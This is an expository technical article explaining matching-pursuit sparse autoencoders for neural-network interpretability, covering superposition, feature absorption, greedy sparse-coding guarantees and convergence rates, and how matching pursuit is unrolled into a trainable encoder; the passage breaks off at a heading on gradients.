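# Matching-pursuit sparse autoencoders: choosing dictionary atoms one at a time against the residual

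## What does a sparse autoencoder's encoder have to do, and where does one pass fall short?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to break the internal activity of a larger network into parts that people can understand. Its input is an activation, the vector of numbers that the larger network computes at one layer for one token of text (a word or part of a word) or one patch of an image. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, this vector has 768 entries, and a single entry tends to respond to several unrelated things. An SAE rewrites the vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The encoder picks the directions and sets their weights, and the decoder adds them up. Most SAEs pick all the directions at once, whereas a matching-pursuit SAE picks one, subtracts its contribution from the vector, and uses the remainder to pick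 the next.

### Features as directions

All SAEs are based on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network encodes each feature (a property of the input that it represents) as a direction in activation space. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), one of two papers that introduced the matching-pursuit SAE, states it formally. An activation $x$ with $m$ entries equals $Dz$, where the $p$ columns of the dictionary $D$, called atoms, are unit vectors and $z$ holds a coefficient for each. There are many more atoms than dimensions ($p \gg m$), any two atoms are nearly orthogonal, and only a few coefficients in $z$ are nonzero for any one input.

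The first two conditions can both hold if the directions are allowed to overlap slightly. A space of $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ mutually orthogonal directions, but by the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, the number of nearly orthogonal directions that fit grows exponentially with $m$. Researchers call this arrangement superposition. Because the directions overlap, every feature slightly affects the readings of the others, and this interference stays small only when few features are present at once.

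Finding the features in an activation is then a sparse coding problem:

$$\min_{z}\ \|x - Dz\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|z\|_0 \le k .$$

Here $\|z\|_0$ counts the non-zero entries of $z$, and its average over inputs is the L0 that SAE papers report. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) splits the task into an inner problem of finding the code $z$ for a given dictionary and an outer problem of improving the dictionary given the codes. The inner problem has no closed-form solution. Classical algorithms tackle it separately for each input, usually over many steps.

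### The standard autoencoder

An SAE replaces that search with a formula whose parameters it learns in training:

$$z = \sigma\big(W^\top (x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b\big), \qquad \hat{x} = Dz + b_{\text{pre}} .$$

The matrix $W$ gives each atom one score, a weighted sum of the entries of $x$. The vectors $b$ and $b_{\text{pre}}$ are learned offsets, and the nonlinearity $\sigma$ turns most of the scores into zeros. Training minimises

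$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\mathcal{R}(z) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} ,$$

that is, the reconstruction error, plus a penalty $\mathcal{R}$ on codes that use too much, plus (in some designs) an auxiliary term that revives atoms which have stopped firing.

The common designs differ mainly in $\sigma$. ReLU keeps every positive score and sets the rest to zero. A penalty on the sum of the coefficients (the L1 norm) limits how many are nonzero, but also shrinks those that remain. JumpReLU, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues introduced to SAEs in *Jumping Ahead* (2024), gives each atom its own learned threshold and passes any score above it unchanged. The threshold is meant to remove the small positive scores that atoms often get when their features are absent. A plain ReLU either keeps these false positives or, with a lower offset, also underestimates the coefficients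 of features that are present. TopK keeps the $k$ largest scores for each input, which lets Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues drop the sparsity penalty in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). BatchTopK, from *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), keeps the $n \times k$ largest scores across a batch of $n$ inputs, so some inputs can use more atoms than others. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the selection across the batch.

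All four rules use the same list of scores, which the encoder computes once from the whole activation, so an encoder that uses any of them is a one-pass encoder.

To compare SAEs, papers usually plot L0 against the variance explained,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathrm{Var}(x)} ,$$

which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction. A good score on both is no proof of good features. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly with a single atom each, simply by having an atom for every point in the space, and would reveal nothing about structure. Hence a second kind of test, sparse probing: take a labelled concept, such as the language of a text, and see how well a simple classifier predicts it from the activation values of only one or a few atoms. If the dictionary contains an atom for the concept, this works. If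 the concept is missing or scattered over many atoms, it works badly.

### Two meanings of "correlated"

Much of the case for matching pursuit concerns "correlated features", a phrase researchers use in two senses. Costa and colleagues mostly use it for geometric overlap, where the inner product of two atoms' directions is far from zero. The largest such overlap in a dictionary is called its coherence. Others use the phrase for features that co-fire, meaning they tend to be present in the same inputs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) control the two separately in *SynthSAEBench*, a benchmark of artificial activations with known features.

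Overlap in direction and co-firing do not imply each other. "Dog" and "bird" may well point in similar directions because both are animals, though no single creature is both. "Golden retriever" always occurs with "dog", yet their directions could still be orthogonal. The distinction matters because overlap causes the encoder to misidentify which atoms are present, while co-firing encourages the wrong atoms to be learned during training.

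The extreme case of co-firing is a hierarchy. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) defines one feature as the child of another if the parent is present whenever the child is. For example, "female name" is a parent of "Lily". Ideally, an SAE would learn an atom for each, and both would fire on the word "Lily". Instead, it often learns one atom for "female names except Lily" and a "Lily" atom that includes the female-name direction. Chanin and colleagues named this "feature absorption".

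Including the parent direction in the child's atom can reduce the number of non-zero coefficients. Let the parent direction be $a$ and the child direction $b$, orthogonal and of length one, so that "Mary" produces the activation $a$ (ignoring what is particular to Mary) and "Lily" produces $a + b$. Reconstructing "Lily" exactly takes two non-zero coefficients with atoms $a$ and $b$, but only one with atoms $a$ and $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$. The encoder only has to give the parent atom a coefficient of zero on "Lily". It can do this linearly with the weights $a - b$, which give 1 on "Mary" and 0 on "Lily".

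Chanin and colleagues saw this happen in a toy model with four orthogonal features in 50 dimensions. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then made feature 1 fire only when feature 0 did. The atom for feature 0 stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present, and the atom for feature 1 combined the directions of both features. The SAE still recovered the other two features cleanly. In real language models, they tested for atoms such as "starts with S" and counted the tokens on which the atom failed, a linear classifier on the raw activation succeeded, and a more specific atom carried the letter information. The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the classifier's true positives. They found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model SAEs they examined, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. The measure probably undercounts absorption,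 since it ignores parent atoms that fire weakly and cases where several atoms absorb a feature together.

No directions overlapped in that toy model. Absorption occurred there because the model was rewarded for using few atoms, and a better encoder under the same reward would also use absorption to reduce the number of atoms.

### Matryoshka training

The main existing remedy accordingly leaves the encoder alone and changes the loss. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, order the atoms and choose a series of prefix lengths $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n = p$. Each prefix of the dictionary must reconstruct the input on its own, and training minimises the sum of the errors:

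$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big\| x - \big(D_{1:m_i}\, z_{1:m_i} + b_{\text{pre}}\big) \big\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} .$$

Suppose the "female name" atom is in the shortest prefix and the "Lily" atom comes much later. The short prefix has to reconstruct "Lily" without the "Lily" atom, so its reconstruction error now increases if the "female name" atom fails to fire on "Lily". Training therefore places general features in early positions and specific ones in later positions.

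Bussmann and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs with 65,536 atoms and five nested prefixes on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model. At an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE, but variance explained fell from 72% to 70%. Training took about 50% longer. Matryoshka SAEs also beat BatchTopK on sparse probing at every sparsity level tested. This makes them the baseline that any new method for hierarchical features has to beat. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) credits them with large reductions in absorption but says their training does not fully fix the faults of SAEs.

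### When one pass is enough

That leaves overlap, which is the encoder's own problem. Put the offsets aside and let the encoder score each atom by its inner product with the activation, so that $W = D$. If $x = Dz$, the score of atom $j$ is

$$D_j^\top x = z_j + \sum_{i \neq j} z_i\, D_j^\top D_i .$$

The first term is the coefficient we want, and the sum is interference from every other feature present. If all the feature directions are orthogonal, the sum is zero and one pass gives the exact coefficient.

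A single pass can still find the right atoms when overlaps are small. Suppose $k$ features are present, each with coefficient 1, and no two atoms overlap by more than $\mu$. An atom that belongs in the code scores at least $1 - (k-1)\mu$, and one that does not scores at most $k\mu$, so a threshold can separate them whenever $\mu < 1/(2k-1)$. This condition is strict, and the standard *SynthSAEBench* model does not meet it. That model has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with 34 present on average. For $k = 34$, overlaps must be below 0.015, but the model's typical feature overlaps with its nearest neighbour by about 0.15.

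But the bound assumes that every overlap is as large as possible and that all the contributions have the same sign. Random directions in 768 dimensions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.04$, with either sign. The contributions of 34 of them mostly cancel, leaving interference of around 0.2 against a true coefficient of 1. At that noise level, a threshold will sort most atoms correctly but make some mistakes. So one pass can work tolerably in superposition if the overlaps are small and unsystematic.

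Systematic overlap between atoms can make a one-pass encoder choose the wrong ones. Suppose $d_1$ and $d_2$ overlap by 0.8, $d_3$ is orthogonal to both, and the activation is $d_1 + 0.5\,d_3$. The three atoms score 1, 0.8 and 0.5, so a TopK encoder with $k = 2$ keeps $d_1$ and $d_2$. It misses $d_3$ and includes $d_2$, which isn't in the activation and scores 0.8 only because it overlaps with $d_1$. If the encoder subtracted $d_1$ before scoring again, the scores would be 0, 0 and 0.5, and it would correctly choose $d_3$.

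A real SAE learns its encoder weights separately, so it does not have to set $W = D$. In this example the learned weights could fix the mistake, because three independent atoms in three dimensions form an invertible matrix, and the inverse removes all interference. But under superposition there are more atoms than dimensions, so no linear map can undo $D$. $W$ also has to apply the same correction to every input, whichever atoms are present.

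O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved this intuition in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*. Their theorem covers all codes with at most $K \ge 2$ non-zero entries out of $N$, projected into $M < N$ dimensions so that an ideal algorithm could still recover them. An encoder made of one linear map and a nonlinearity cannot recover them all. They call this shortfall the amortisation gap, meaning the accuracy lost by replacing a search for each input with one learned formula. The theorem shows only that the gap is not zero, so its size has to be measured. In their small synthetic setting (16 features, 8 dimensions, 3 present at a time), sparse coding, which optimises the code input by input, matched the true codes more than 10% better than the SAE did. They did not test TopK or JumpReLU encoders, and their synthetic features were uncorrelated.

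A one-pass encoder works best when the atoms are nearly orthogonal, so training may also favour dictionaries of such atoms, whether or not the network's own features are nearly orthogonal. Costa and colleagues draw this conclusion from experiments on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that share strokes and whose natural parts overlap a good deal.

The simple encoder is fast, and some researchers chose it deliberately because they worried that a stronger one might find structure that the network itself never uses. O'Neill and colleagues think this is too cautious, but their evidence on GPT-2 small is mixed. A language model could explain the features from an encoder with one hidden layer much better than an SAE's (a median score of 0.83 against roughly 0.6). Iterative sparse coding, which is more similar to matching pursuit, did no better than the SAE, and they suspect this was due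 to poor tuning. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso warn that more expressive encoders can easily overfit.

Matching pursuit addresses the overlap problem directly because it rescores every atom after each subtraction. Does this recover overlapping and hierarchical features that a single pass gets wrong, or does it mainly lower reconstruction error? Is the result worth the extra compute?

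## How does matching pursuit choose atoms, and what is proved about it?

For each input, matching pursuit runs a short search that picks the best single atom at each step. An exhaustive search for the best 34 atoms out of 16,384, the sizes in the standard *SynthSAEBench* model, would have to try more than $10^{104}$ sets. Davis, Mallat and Zhang (1994), in *Adaptive time-frequency decompositions*, point out that finding the optimal expansion in a redundant dictionary is NP-hard, so nobody expects a fast algorithm that always finds it.

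*Matching pursuits with time-frequency dictionaries* (Mallat and Zhang, 1993) introduced the algorithm to decompose signals into waveforms such as Gabor functions, which are short bursts of oscillation. According to Tropp's *Greed is Good* (2004), statisticians already had the same procedure under the name projection pursuit regression, and approximation theorists call it the pure greedy algorithm.

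### The algorithm

The residual $r$ starts as the whole activation, and every coefficient starts at zero. Each step then does three things:

1. Score every atom by its inner product with the residual.
2. Pick the atom whose score is largest in absolute value.
3. Add the score to that atom's coefficient, and subtract the score times the atom from the residual.

In symbols, step $t$ is

$$j_t = \arg\max_j |D_j^\top r_{t-1}|, \qquad c_t = D_{j_t}^\top r_{t-1}, \qquad r_t = r_{t-1} - c_t D_{j_t} .$$

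The loop ends after a set number of steps, or when the residual is small enough. Since the atoms have length one, scaling the chosen atom by $c_t$ brings it as close as possible to the residual, so each step removes as much error as any single atom could. Pati, Rezaiifar and Krishnaprasad (1993), in *Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*, restate Mallat and Zhang's rule slightly more loosely, accepting any atom that scores at least a fixed fraction of the best score. An infinite dictionary needs this looser rule because it may have no best atom.

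For example, the unit-length atoms $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$ have an inner product of 0.6. If the activation is $x = 2d_1 + d_2 = (2.6, 0.8)$, an encoder that scores each atom once by its inner product with $x$ gets 2.6 for $d_1$ and 2.2 for $d_2$. Both scores are too high because each includes 0.6 times the other atom's coefficient. The reconstruction is $(3.92, 1.76)$, which has an error of length 1.63 for an activation of length 2.72.

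Matching pursuit also starts with $d_1$ at 2.6, but subtracts it before scoring again. That leaves $(0, 0.8)$, on which $d_2$ scores 0.64, and the new residual is $(-0.384, 0.288)$. Two picks have now found the right atoms with the wrong coefficients, and further picks have to go back to the same atoms and correct them:

| Step | Atom | Score | Coefficient of $d_1$ | Coefficient of $d_2$ | Length of residual |
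|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | 0 | 0 | 2.720 |
| 1 | $d_1$ | 2.600 | 2.600 | 0 | 0.800 |
| 2 | $d_2$ | 0.640 | 2.600 | 0.640 | 0.480 |
| 3 | $d_1$ | −0.384 | 2.216 | 0.640 | 0.288 |
| 4 | $d_2$ | 0.230 | 2.216 | 0.870 | 0.173 |
| 5 | $d_1$ | −0.138 | 2.078 | 0.870 | 0.104 |
| 6 | $d_2$ | 0.083 | 2.078 | 0.953 | 0.062 |

The code approaches $(2, 1)$ but never reaches it. After the first step, each pick multiplies the length of the residual by 0.6, the overlap between the atoms. If the overlap were 0.95, each pick would shorten the residual by only 5%.

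A separately trained linear encoder could solve this case in a single pass, using the weights $(1, -0.75)$ and $(0, 1.25)$ to turn $(2.6, 0.8)$ into exactly 2 and 1. This works only when there are no more atoms than dimensions.

### Orthogonality, energy and convergence

Two facts about each step follow directly from the update. Multiply it by the atom just picked, and use the atom's unit length:

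$$D_{j_t}^\top r_t = D_{j_t}^\top r_{t-1} - c_t\, D_{j_t}^\top D_{j_t} = c_t - c_t = 0 .$$

The residual is therefore orthogonal to the last atom. Since $r_{t-1} = r_t + c_t D_{j_t}$ is then a sum of two perpendicular vectors, Pythagoras gives

$$\|r_{t-1}\|_2^2 = \|r_t\|_2^2 + c_t^2 ,$$

so the energy of the residual, its squared length, falls by exactly the squared coefficient. In the example it goes from 7.4 to 0.64 with the first pick, a drop of $2.6^2$, and from 0.64 to 0.2304 with the second, a drop of $0.64^2$. The orthogonality covers only the last atom. After the second pick, $d_1$ scores −0.384 again, although it scored zero one step earlier.

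The energy falls all the way to the part that the dictionary cannot express. To see why, look at the component of the residual inside the span of the atoms. No non-zero vector in that span is orthogonal to every atom, so in a finite-dimensional space there is some $\delta > 0$ such that the best atom always scores at least $\delta$ times the length of that component. Each step removes at least a share $\delta^2$ of its energy. If $P$ is the projection onto the span, then

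$$\|P r_t\|_2^2 \le (1 - \delta^2)^t\, \|P x\|_2^2 .$$

The reconstruction converges to $Px$, the closest point to the activation that the dictionary can reach, and it does so exponentially.

A residual that shrinks to zero is little evidence that the atoms are meaningful. If the atoms span the whole activation space, as they easily can when there are many more atoms than dimensions, the residual goes to zero for every input, even if the atoms are random or the activation is pure noise. Davis and colleagues describe matching pursuit as a chaotic map whose attractors define a generic noise with respect to the dictionary. Atoms picked late may well be fitting residuals with no recognisable structure left.

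The published pseudocode for the MP-SAE picks the atom with the largest signed score, whereas Mallat and Zhang's rule uses the largest absolute score. After the second pick in the example, the signed scores are −0.384 and 0, so the signed rule keeps picking $d_2$ and adding zero to its coefficient, and the code stays at $(2.6, 0.64)$. Costa and colleagues take their convergence result from Mallat and Zhang's theorem, which covers the absolute rule. The two rules agree if the dictionary contains the negative of every atom. A large dictionary may not need exact negatives to keep the error falling, because if its atoms point in all directions, one of them always scores above zero. But while the winning score stays positive, the signed rule can't lower a coefficient that is already too high, so other atoms have to make the correction, and those atoms may not belong in the code.

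### Orthogonal matching pursuit

Pati and colleagues avoided this slow convergence with orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP), which picks atoms by the same rule but recomputes the coefficients of all the chosen atoms by least squares after each pick. In the example, OMP first picks $d_1$ with coefficient 2.6, then picks $d_2$ and solves for the pair of coefficients that best reconstructs $x$, which is exactly $(2, 1)$.

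OMP can refit by updating the existing coefficients instead of starting from scratch. It splits the new atom into a combination of the earlier atoms and a remainder $\gamma$ orthogonal to them all. Here $d_2 = 0.6\,d_1 + \gamma$ with $\gamma = (0, 0.8)$. The new atom's coefficient is its score divided by the squared length of $\gamma$, or $0.64/0.64 = 1$. The coefficient of $d_1$ then drops by 0.6 times that, from 2.6 to 2. The residual's energy falls by the squared score divided by $\|\gamma\|_2^2$. Since $\gamma$ has length at most one, this reduction is at least as large as the one plain matching pursuit would get from the same atom.

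In OMP, the residual is orthogonal to every chosen atom, so the algorithm never picks an atom twice. With a finite dictionary, it finishes in at most as many picks as there are atoms, and in $m$ dimensions it needs at most $m$ picks. Each pick adds a new atom to the code, whereas plain matching pursuit can pick the same atom again, so its L0 can be lower than its number of steps.

Whether the refit saves computation depends on the signal. Pati and colleagues compared OMP with plain matching pursuit on a dictionary of 351 wavelets. On one signal, OMP needed far fewer iterations but 3 to 8 times more computation to reach a given error. On another signal, an exact combination of three atoms, OMP finished in three iterations and plain matching pursuit needed about 20 times as much computation. They conjectured, without a rigorous argument, that OMP would need less computation than matching pursuit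 for very redundant dictionaries. Tropp traces OMP back to a 1989 paper by Chen, Billings and Luo.

### A third atom

The dictionary so far held only the two correct atoms, so neither algorithm could pick a wrong one. Suppose we add $d_3 = (2, 1)/\sqrt{5}$, which points halfway between $d_1$ and $d_2$. On the same activation it scores $6/\sqrt{5} \approx 2.68$, more than the 2.6 of $d_1$, so matching pursuit and OMP both pick it first even though it is absent from the true code. A TopK encoder with $W = D$ would also rank $d_3$ first. The scores for the first greedy pick always come from one linear step applied to the whole activation, so choosing atoms one at a time cannot improve on a single pass until the second pick.

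The residual after $d_3$ is $(0.2, -0.4)$, on which $d_1$ scores 0.2 and $d_2$ scores −0.2. Depending on how it breaks the tie, OMP ends with $1.79\,d_3 + 1.00\,d_1$ or with $3.58\,d_3 - 1.00\,d_2$. Both reconstruct the activation perfectly with two atoms, as does the true code, $2d_1 + 1d_2$. Only the statistics of many activations could give a reason to prefer the true code. By a theorem that Tropp cites, every code of $k$ atoms is unique exactly when $k$ is less than half the size of the smallest linearly dependent set of atoms. Three atoms in a plane are linearly dependent, so here the theorem guarantees uniqueness only for codes with a single atom.

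Greedy selection can also fail when the true code is unique. If $d_3$ is tilted slightly out of the plane, so that its component in the plane has length 0.98, the three atoms become independent and $2d_1 + 1d_2$ is the only exact code. The tilted atom still has the highest score, 2.63, so both methods still pick it first. OMP picks $d_1$ next, which leaves a residual of length 0.33, whereas $d_1$ and $d_2$ together would leave none. If allowed a third pick, OMP chooses $d_2$, refits all three coefficients, and gives the tilted atom a coefficient of exactly zero. Plain matching pursuit can only shrink the unwanted coefficient gradually, over many picks.

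$d_3$ points in the same direction as $d_1 + d_2$, so it is the same kind of atom as the combined "Lily" atom in feature absorption. If a dictionary has already absorbed a feature, matching pursuit reproduces the absorption. On the "Lily" activation $a + b$, the parent atom $a$ scores 1 and the combined atom scores 1.41. Matching pursuit picks the combined atom, which leaves a residual of zero, so it never activates the parent.

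### When the right code is certain

Tropp found a condition that rules such failures out. Let $\Phi$ be the matrix of the atoms that truly make up the activation, and $\Phi^+$ its pseudoinverse, so that $\Phi^+\psi$ lists the coefficients of the best approximation of another atom $\psi$ by the true ones. OMP recovers the code if

$$\max_{\psi}\ \|\Phi^+ \psi\|_1 < 1 ,$$

where $\psi$ runs over all the atoms outside the code. In the flat three-atom example $d_3 = 0.559\,d_1 + 0.559\,d_2$. The coefficients sum to 1.118, and the condition fails.

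The proof compares the scores of true atoms with those of outside atoms. As long as OMP has picked only true atoms, the residual lies in their span, so an outside atom's score is a combination of the true atoms' scores with coefficients $\Phi^+\psi$. For instance, the score of $d_3$ is $0.559 \times (2.6 + 2.2) = 2.68$. An outside atom's score cannot exceed the largest true score times the sum of the absolute coefficients. If that sum is below one for every outside atom, OMP always picks a true atom, and since it never repeats a pick, it finds all $k$ atoms in $k$ picks.

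The condition guarantees recovery for every possible set of coefficients, so some activations can still be recovered when it fails. In the example, if the coefficient of $d_1$ is 2, greedy selection picks a correct first atom as long as the coefficient of $d_2$ is positive and below about 0.72. Greedy selection easily finds a clearly dominant atom, but when atoms have similar strength, it is more likely to choose one that resembles a blend of them. Tropp also proved a partial converse. If all codes of $k$ atoms are unique but the condition fails for some set of atoms, then OMP cannot recover certain combinations of that set, as happens with the tilted atom.

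In practice nobody knows the true atoms in advance, so Tropp replaced the condition with one on the dictionary alone. Coherence, $\mu$, records only the single largest overlap, and one pair of similar atoms can make it misleadingly high. The Babel function, which Tropp calls cumulative coherence, adds up the overlaps between one atom and a group of $r$ others, and takes the worst case:

$$\mu_1(r) = \max_{|S| = r}\ \max_{j \notin S}\ \sum_{i \in S} |D_i^\top D_j| .$$

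OMP recovers every code of $k$ atoms if

$$\mu_1(k-1) + \mu_1(k) < 1 , \qquad \text{and in particular if} \qquad k < \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\Big) .$$

Tropp illustrates the gain with a dictionary of decaying atoms, in which atoms $i$ and $j$ overlap by $0.2^{|i-j|}$. Its coherence is 0.2, so the simpler bound covers codes of at most two atoms. But distant atoms hardly overlap, and the Babel function stays below 0.5 however large the group, which guarantees recovery of any finite combination.

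The coherence bound is algebraically the same as $\mu < 1/(2k-1)$, the condition under which a one-pass threshold can separate the right atoms from the wrong ones when all coefficients are equal. If the coefficients differ, the same argument requires the smallest to exceed $(2k-1)\mu$ times the largest, whereas OMP's guarantee holds for any coefficients. For example, with three atoms present and a coherence of 0.15, a one-pass encoder is guaranteed to select the right atoms only if the weakest coefficient is more than three quarters of the strongest. By these worst-case bounds, the advantage of the greedy method is that it can recover weak features even when much stronger ones are present. *Atoms of all channels, unite!* (Gribonval, Rauhut and colleagues, 2007) analyses both one-pass thresholding and a greedy pursuit for several signals at once, and states conditions for both in terms of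 the Babel function.

Neither guarantee applies at the scale of an SAE. The standard *SynthSAEBench* model fails the coherence bound. Tropp gives a lower limit on the coherence of any dictionary with $p$ atoms in $m$ dimensions, $\sqrt{(p-m)/(m(p-1))}$, which is 0.035 for the model's 16,384 atoms in 768 dimensions. Even a dictionary that reached this limit would have a coherence guarantee only for codes of up to 14 atoms, and the model's codes average 34. OMP may still succeed on most inputs, but these theorems do not guarantee it.

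Real activations are not exactly sparse, and Tropp proved a weaker result for such signals. If $\mu_1(k) \le 1/3$, the error after OMP selects $k$ atoms is at most $\sqrt{1 + 6k}$ times the smallest error that any $k$ atoms could achieve. For ten atoms that factor is 7.8, and Tropp treats the theorem as qualitative.

The MP-SAE uses plain matching pursuit, and there the guarantee changes. Gribonval and Vandergheynst (2004), in *On the exponential convergence of Matching Pursuits in quasi-incoherent dictionaries*, noticed that Tropp's proof needs only a residual that stays in the span of the true atoms, and plain matching pursuit satisfies this as well. Under the same condition it picks only correct atoms at every step. It does not finish after $k$ steps, though, so they speak of stability, not recovery. When the coherence bound holds, the residual obeys

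$$\|r_t\|_2^2 \le \Big(\big(1 - \tfrac{1}{k}\big)(1 + \mu)\Big)^t\, \|x\|_2^2 .$$

The decay estimate can be loose. It applies to the original dictionary of $d_1$ and $d_2$ alone, which has no wrong atom to pick, and guarantees that each step leaves at most 80% of the energy. The first step actually leaves 36%. For activations that are only approximately sparse, they show that if $k < (1 + 1/\mu)/4$, matching pursuit picks atoms from the best $k$-atom approximation for a certain number of steps. After those steps, its error is within a factor $\sqrt{1 + 4k}$ of that approximation's error.

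### Dictionaries with groups of similar atoms

Low coherence is exactly what a dictionary of overlapping features lacks, so a guarantee that tolerates some overlap would be more useful. Peotta and Vandergheynst (2003), in *MP in Block Quasi-Incoherent Dictionaries*, proved one for dictionaries that split into blocks, where atoms may be very similar within a block but overlap little across blocks. Suppose the activation lies in the span of $n$ blocks. Let $\rho$ be the largest dimension that any block spans, and $\mu_B(n)$ a Babel function that counts only overlaps between blocks. Finally, choose from each block the basis whose atoms overlap least, and let $b$ measure the overlap that remains. If

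$$\rho\,\mu_B(n) + b + \rho\,\mu_B(n-1) < 1 ,$$

then matching pursuit picks atoms only from the correct blocks, and converges exponentially. When every block holds a single atom, $\rho = 1$ and $b = 0$, and this becomes Tropp's condition again. Near-duplicates inside a block do no harm, since only its best basis enters the formula.

Treated as one block, $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ span two dimensions. The block's best basis is $d_1$ with $d_2$, so $b = 0.6$. For an activation made from this block alone, the condition holds if every atom from another block overlaps with each of these three by less than 0.2, provided the other blocks are no larger and have no more internal overlap. The theorem then guarantees that matching pursuit chooses only from $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$, but not that it chooses the ones the activation contains. It can still start with $d_3$, as it does here.

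Costa and colleagues cite the journal version, *Matching Pursuit with Block Incoherent Dictionaries* (2007), for the claim that matching pursuit can accurately recover the active components of a highly coherent dictionary. The theorem supports this claim for blocks of atoms. If the features of interest are individual atoms within a block, such as different breeds of dog, it does not guarantee that matching pursuit will find the right one.

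### How fast the error falls in the worst case

These results all need a favourable dictionary, but approximation theorists have also bounded the error of greedy selection for any dictionary, including infinite ones. They measure the difficulty of an input by $A$, the smallest sum of absolute coefficients needed to build it from the dictionary. For every input with a finite $A$, some combination of $n$ atoms has an error of at most $A\,n^{-1/2}$, and no better exponent holds in general. *Optimal Convergence Rates for the Orthogonal Greedy Algorithm* (2021) recounts that OMP matches this rate up to a constant.

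Plain matching pursuit has a weaker guarantee than OMP, whose error falls at least as fast as $n^{-1/2}$ after $n$ steps, and finding its exact worst-case rate took decades. DeVore and Temlyakov proved that the error falls at least as fast as $n^{-1/6}$. Konyagin and Temlyakov improved the exponent to $11/62 \approx 0.177$, and Sil'nichenko improved it to about 0.182. Specially built dictionaries ruled out a general guarantee with any exponent above 0.27, and later above 0.1898. *Sharp Convergence Rates for Matching Pursuit* (Klusowski and Siegel, 2023) closed the gap by constructing, for any exponent larger than Sil'nichenko's, a dictionary and an input on which matching pursuit converges more slowly. The sharp rate is therefore about $n^{-0.182}$. At that rate, halving the guaranteed error takes about 45 times as many steps, compared with four times as many for OMP.

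This is consistent with the exponential convergence above, because the exponential bound depends on $\delta$, which is specific to each dictionary and may be very small, while the polynomial bound holds for all dictionaries at once. Klusowski and Siegel's bad dictionary is in an infinite-dimensional space, and an SAE is unlikely to learn anything like it.

Matching pursuit can also be modified to subtract only a fixed fraction of the projection at each step, a change known as shrinkage. This adds little computation, and Klusowski and Siegel show that any amount of shrinkage gives a better worst-case exponent than full steps do. The guaranteed exponent rises towards 0.305 as the fraction approaches zero, but the constant in front of the bound grows without limit, and the rate remains much slower than OMP's.

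## How is matching pursuit turned into a trainable autoencoder?

Matching pursuit starts with a dictionary. Mallat and Zhang could design theirs by hand, but nobody knows in advance which directions a neural network uses, so an SAE has to learn them.

Two well-known dictionary learning methods that predate SAEs, MOD (1999) and K-SVD (2006), alternate between coding the data and updating the dictionary. With the dictionary fixed, a sparse coding algorithm, often a greedy one such as OMP, finds a code for every training example. With the codes fixed, MOD solves a least-squares problem for the whole dictionary, while K-SVD updates one atom at a time. Every example must then be coded again with the new dictionary, which Costa and colleagues identify as the main bottleneck.

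### Unrolling an algorithm into layers

Unrolling turns the search into a fixed number of steps and treats each step as a layer of a neural network. The idea goes back to LISTA, which Gregor and LeCun introduced in 2010 as a learned version of the iterative soft-thresholding algorithm (ISTA). One step of ISTA updates the code by

$$z \leftarrow S_{\eta\lambda}\big(z + \eta\, D^\top (x - Dz)\big) ,$$

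where $\eta$ is a step size and $S_{\eta\lambda}$ moves every entry towards zero by $\eta\lambda$, stopping at zero. This is a linear map followed by a simple nonlinearity, just like a network layer. LISTA runs a small number of these layers and learns their weights, which gets it close to the solution in far fewer steps than ISTA needs.

An ordinary ReLU encoder is very similar to a single unrolled step of ISTA. If the code starts at zero, this step gives $S_{\eta\lambda}(\eta D^\top x)$. Keeping only the positive entries gives a ReLU encoder with weights $\eta D$ and offset $-\eta\lambda$. The MP-SAE instead unrolls many steps of matching pursuit.

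In an unrolled autoencoder, the forward pass does the sparse coding and the backward pass improves the dictionary, so each batch of activations updates the dictionary without a separate round of coding over the whole training set.

### The encoder and its loss

The MP-SAE of Costa and colleagues runs matching pursuit for $T$ steps on a learned dictionary $D$ of unit-length atoms. It differs from the classical algorithm in two ways. First, it subtracts a learned offset $b_{\text{pre}}$ from the input, so the residual starts at $r_0 = x - b_{\text{pre}}$, and adds the offset back at the end to give $\hat{x} = Dz + b_{\text{pre}}$. Second, each step picks the atom with the highest signed score, $j_t = \arg\max_j D_j^\top r_{t-1}$.

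Training minimises $\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2$, which is the squared norm of the last residual, $\|r_T\|_2^2$. The code can't have more than $T$ non-zero entries, so the loss needs no sparsity penalty.

The encoder scores atoms with the same dictionary that the decoder uses, so it has no weights of its own. With 16,384 atoms in 768 dimensions, the model has about 12.6 million weights, whereas an SAE with a separate encoder has about 25.2 million.

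Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use the same encoder without the offset, so their atoms also have to reconstruct any constant part of the activations. In their benchmark the constant has length 0.5 and the average activation has length 28, so leaving out the offset probably has little effect. If the constant part were large, reconstructing it could use up a pick on every input.

Each score is a linear function of the current residual, but the residual depends on which atoms the encoder has already picked. The code is therefore a linear function of the activation (apart from the offset) only among activations that lead to the same sequence of picks, and a different sequence gives a different function. *From Flat to Hierarchical* argues that this lets the MP-SAE extract features that no single linear map could read from the activation.

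### Gradients when the choice is discrete

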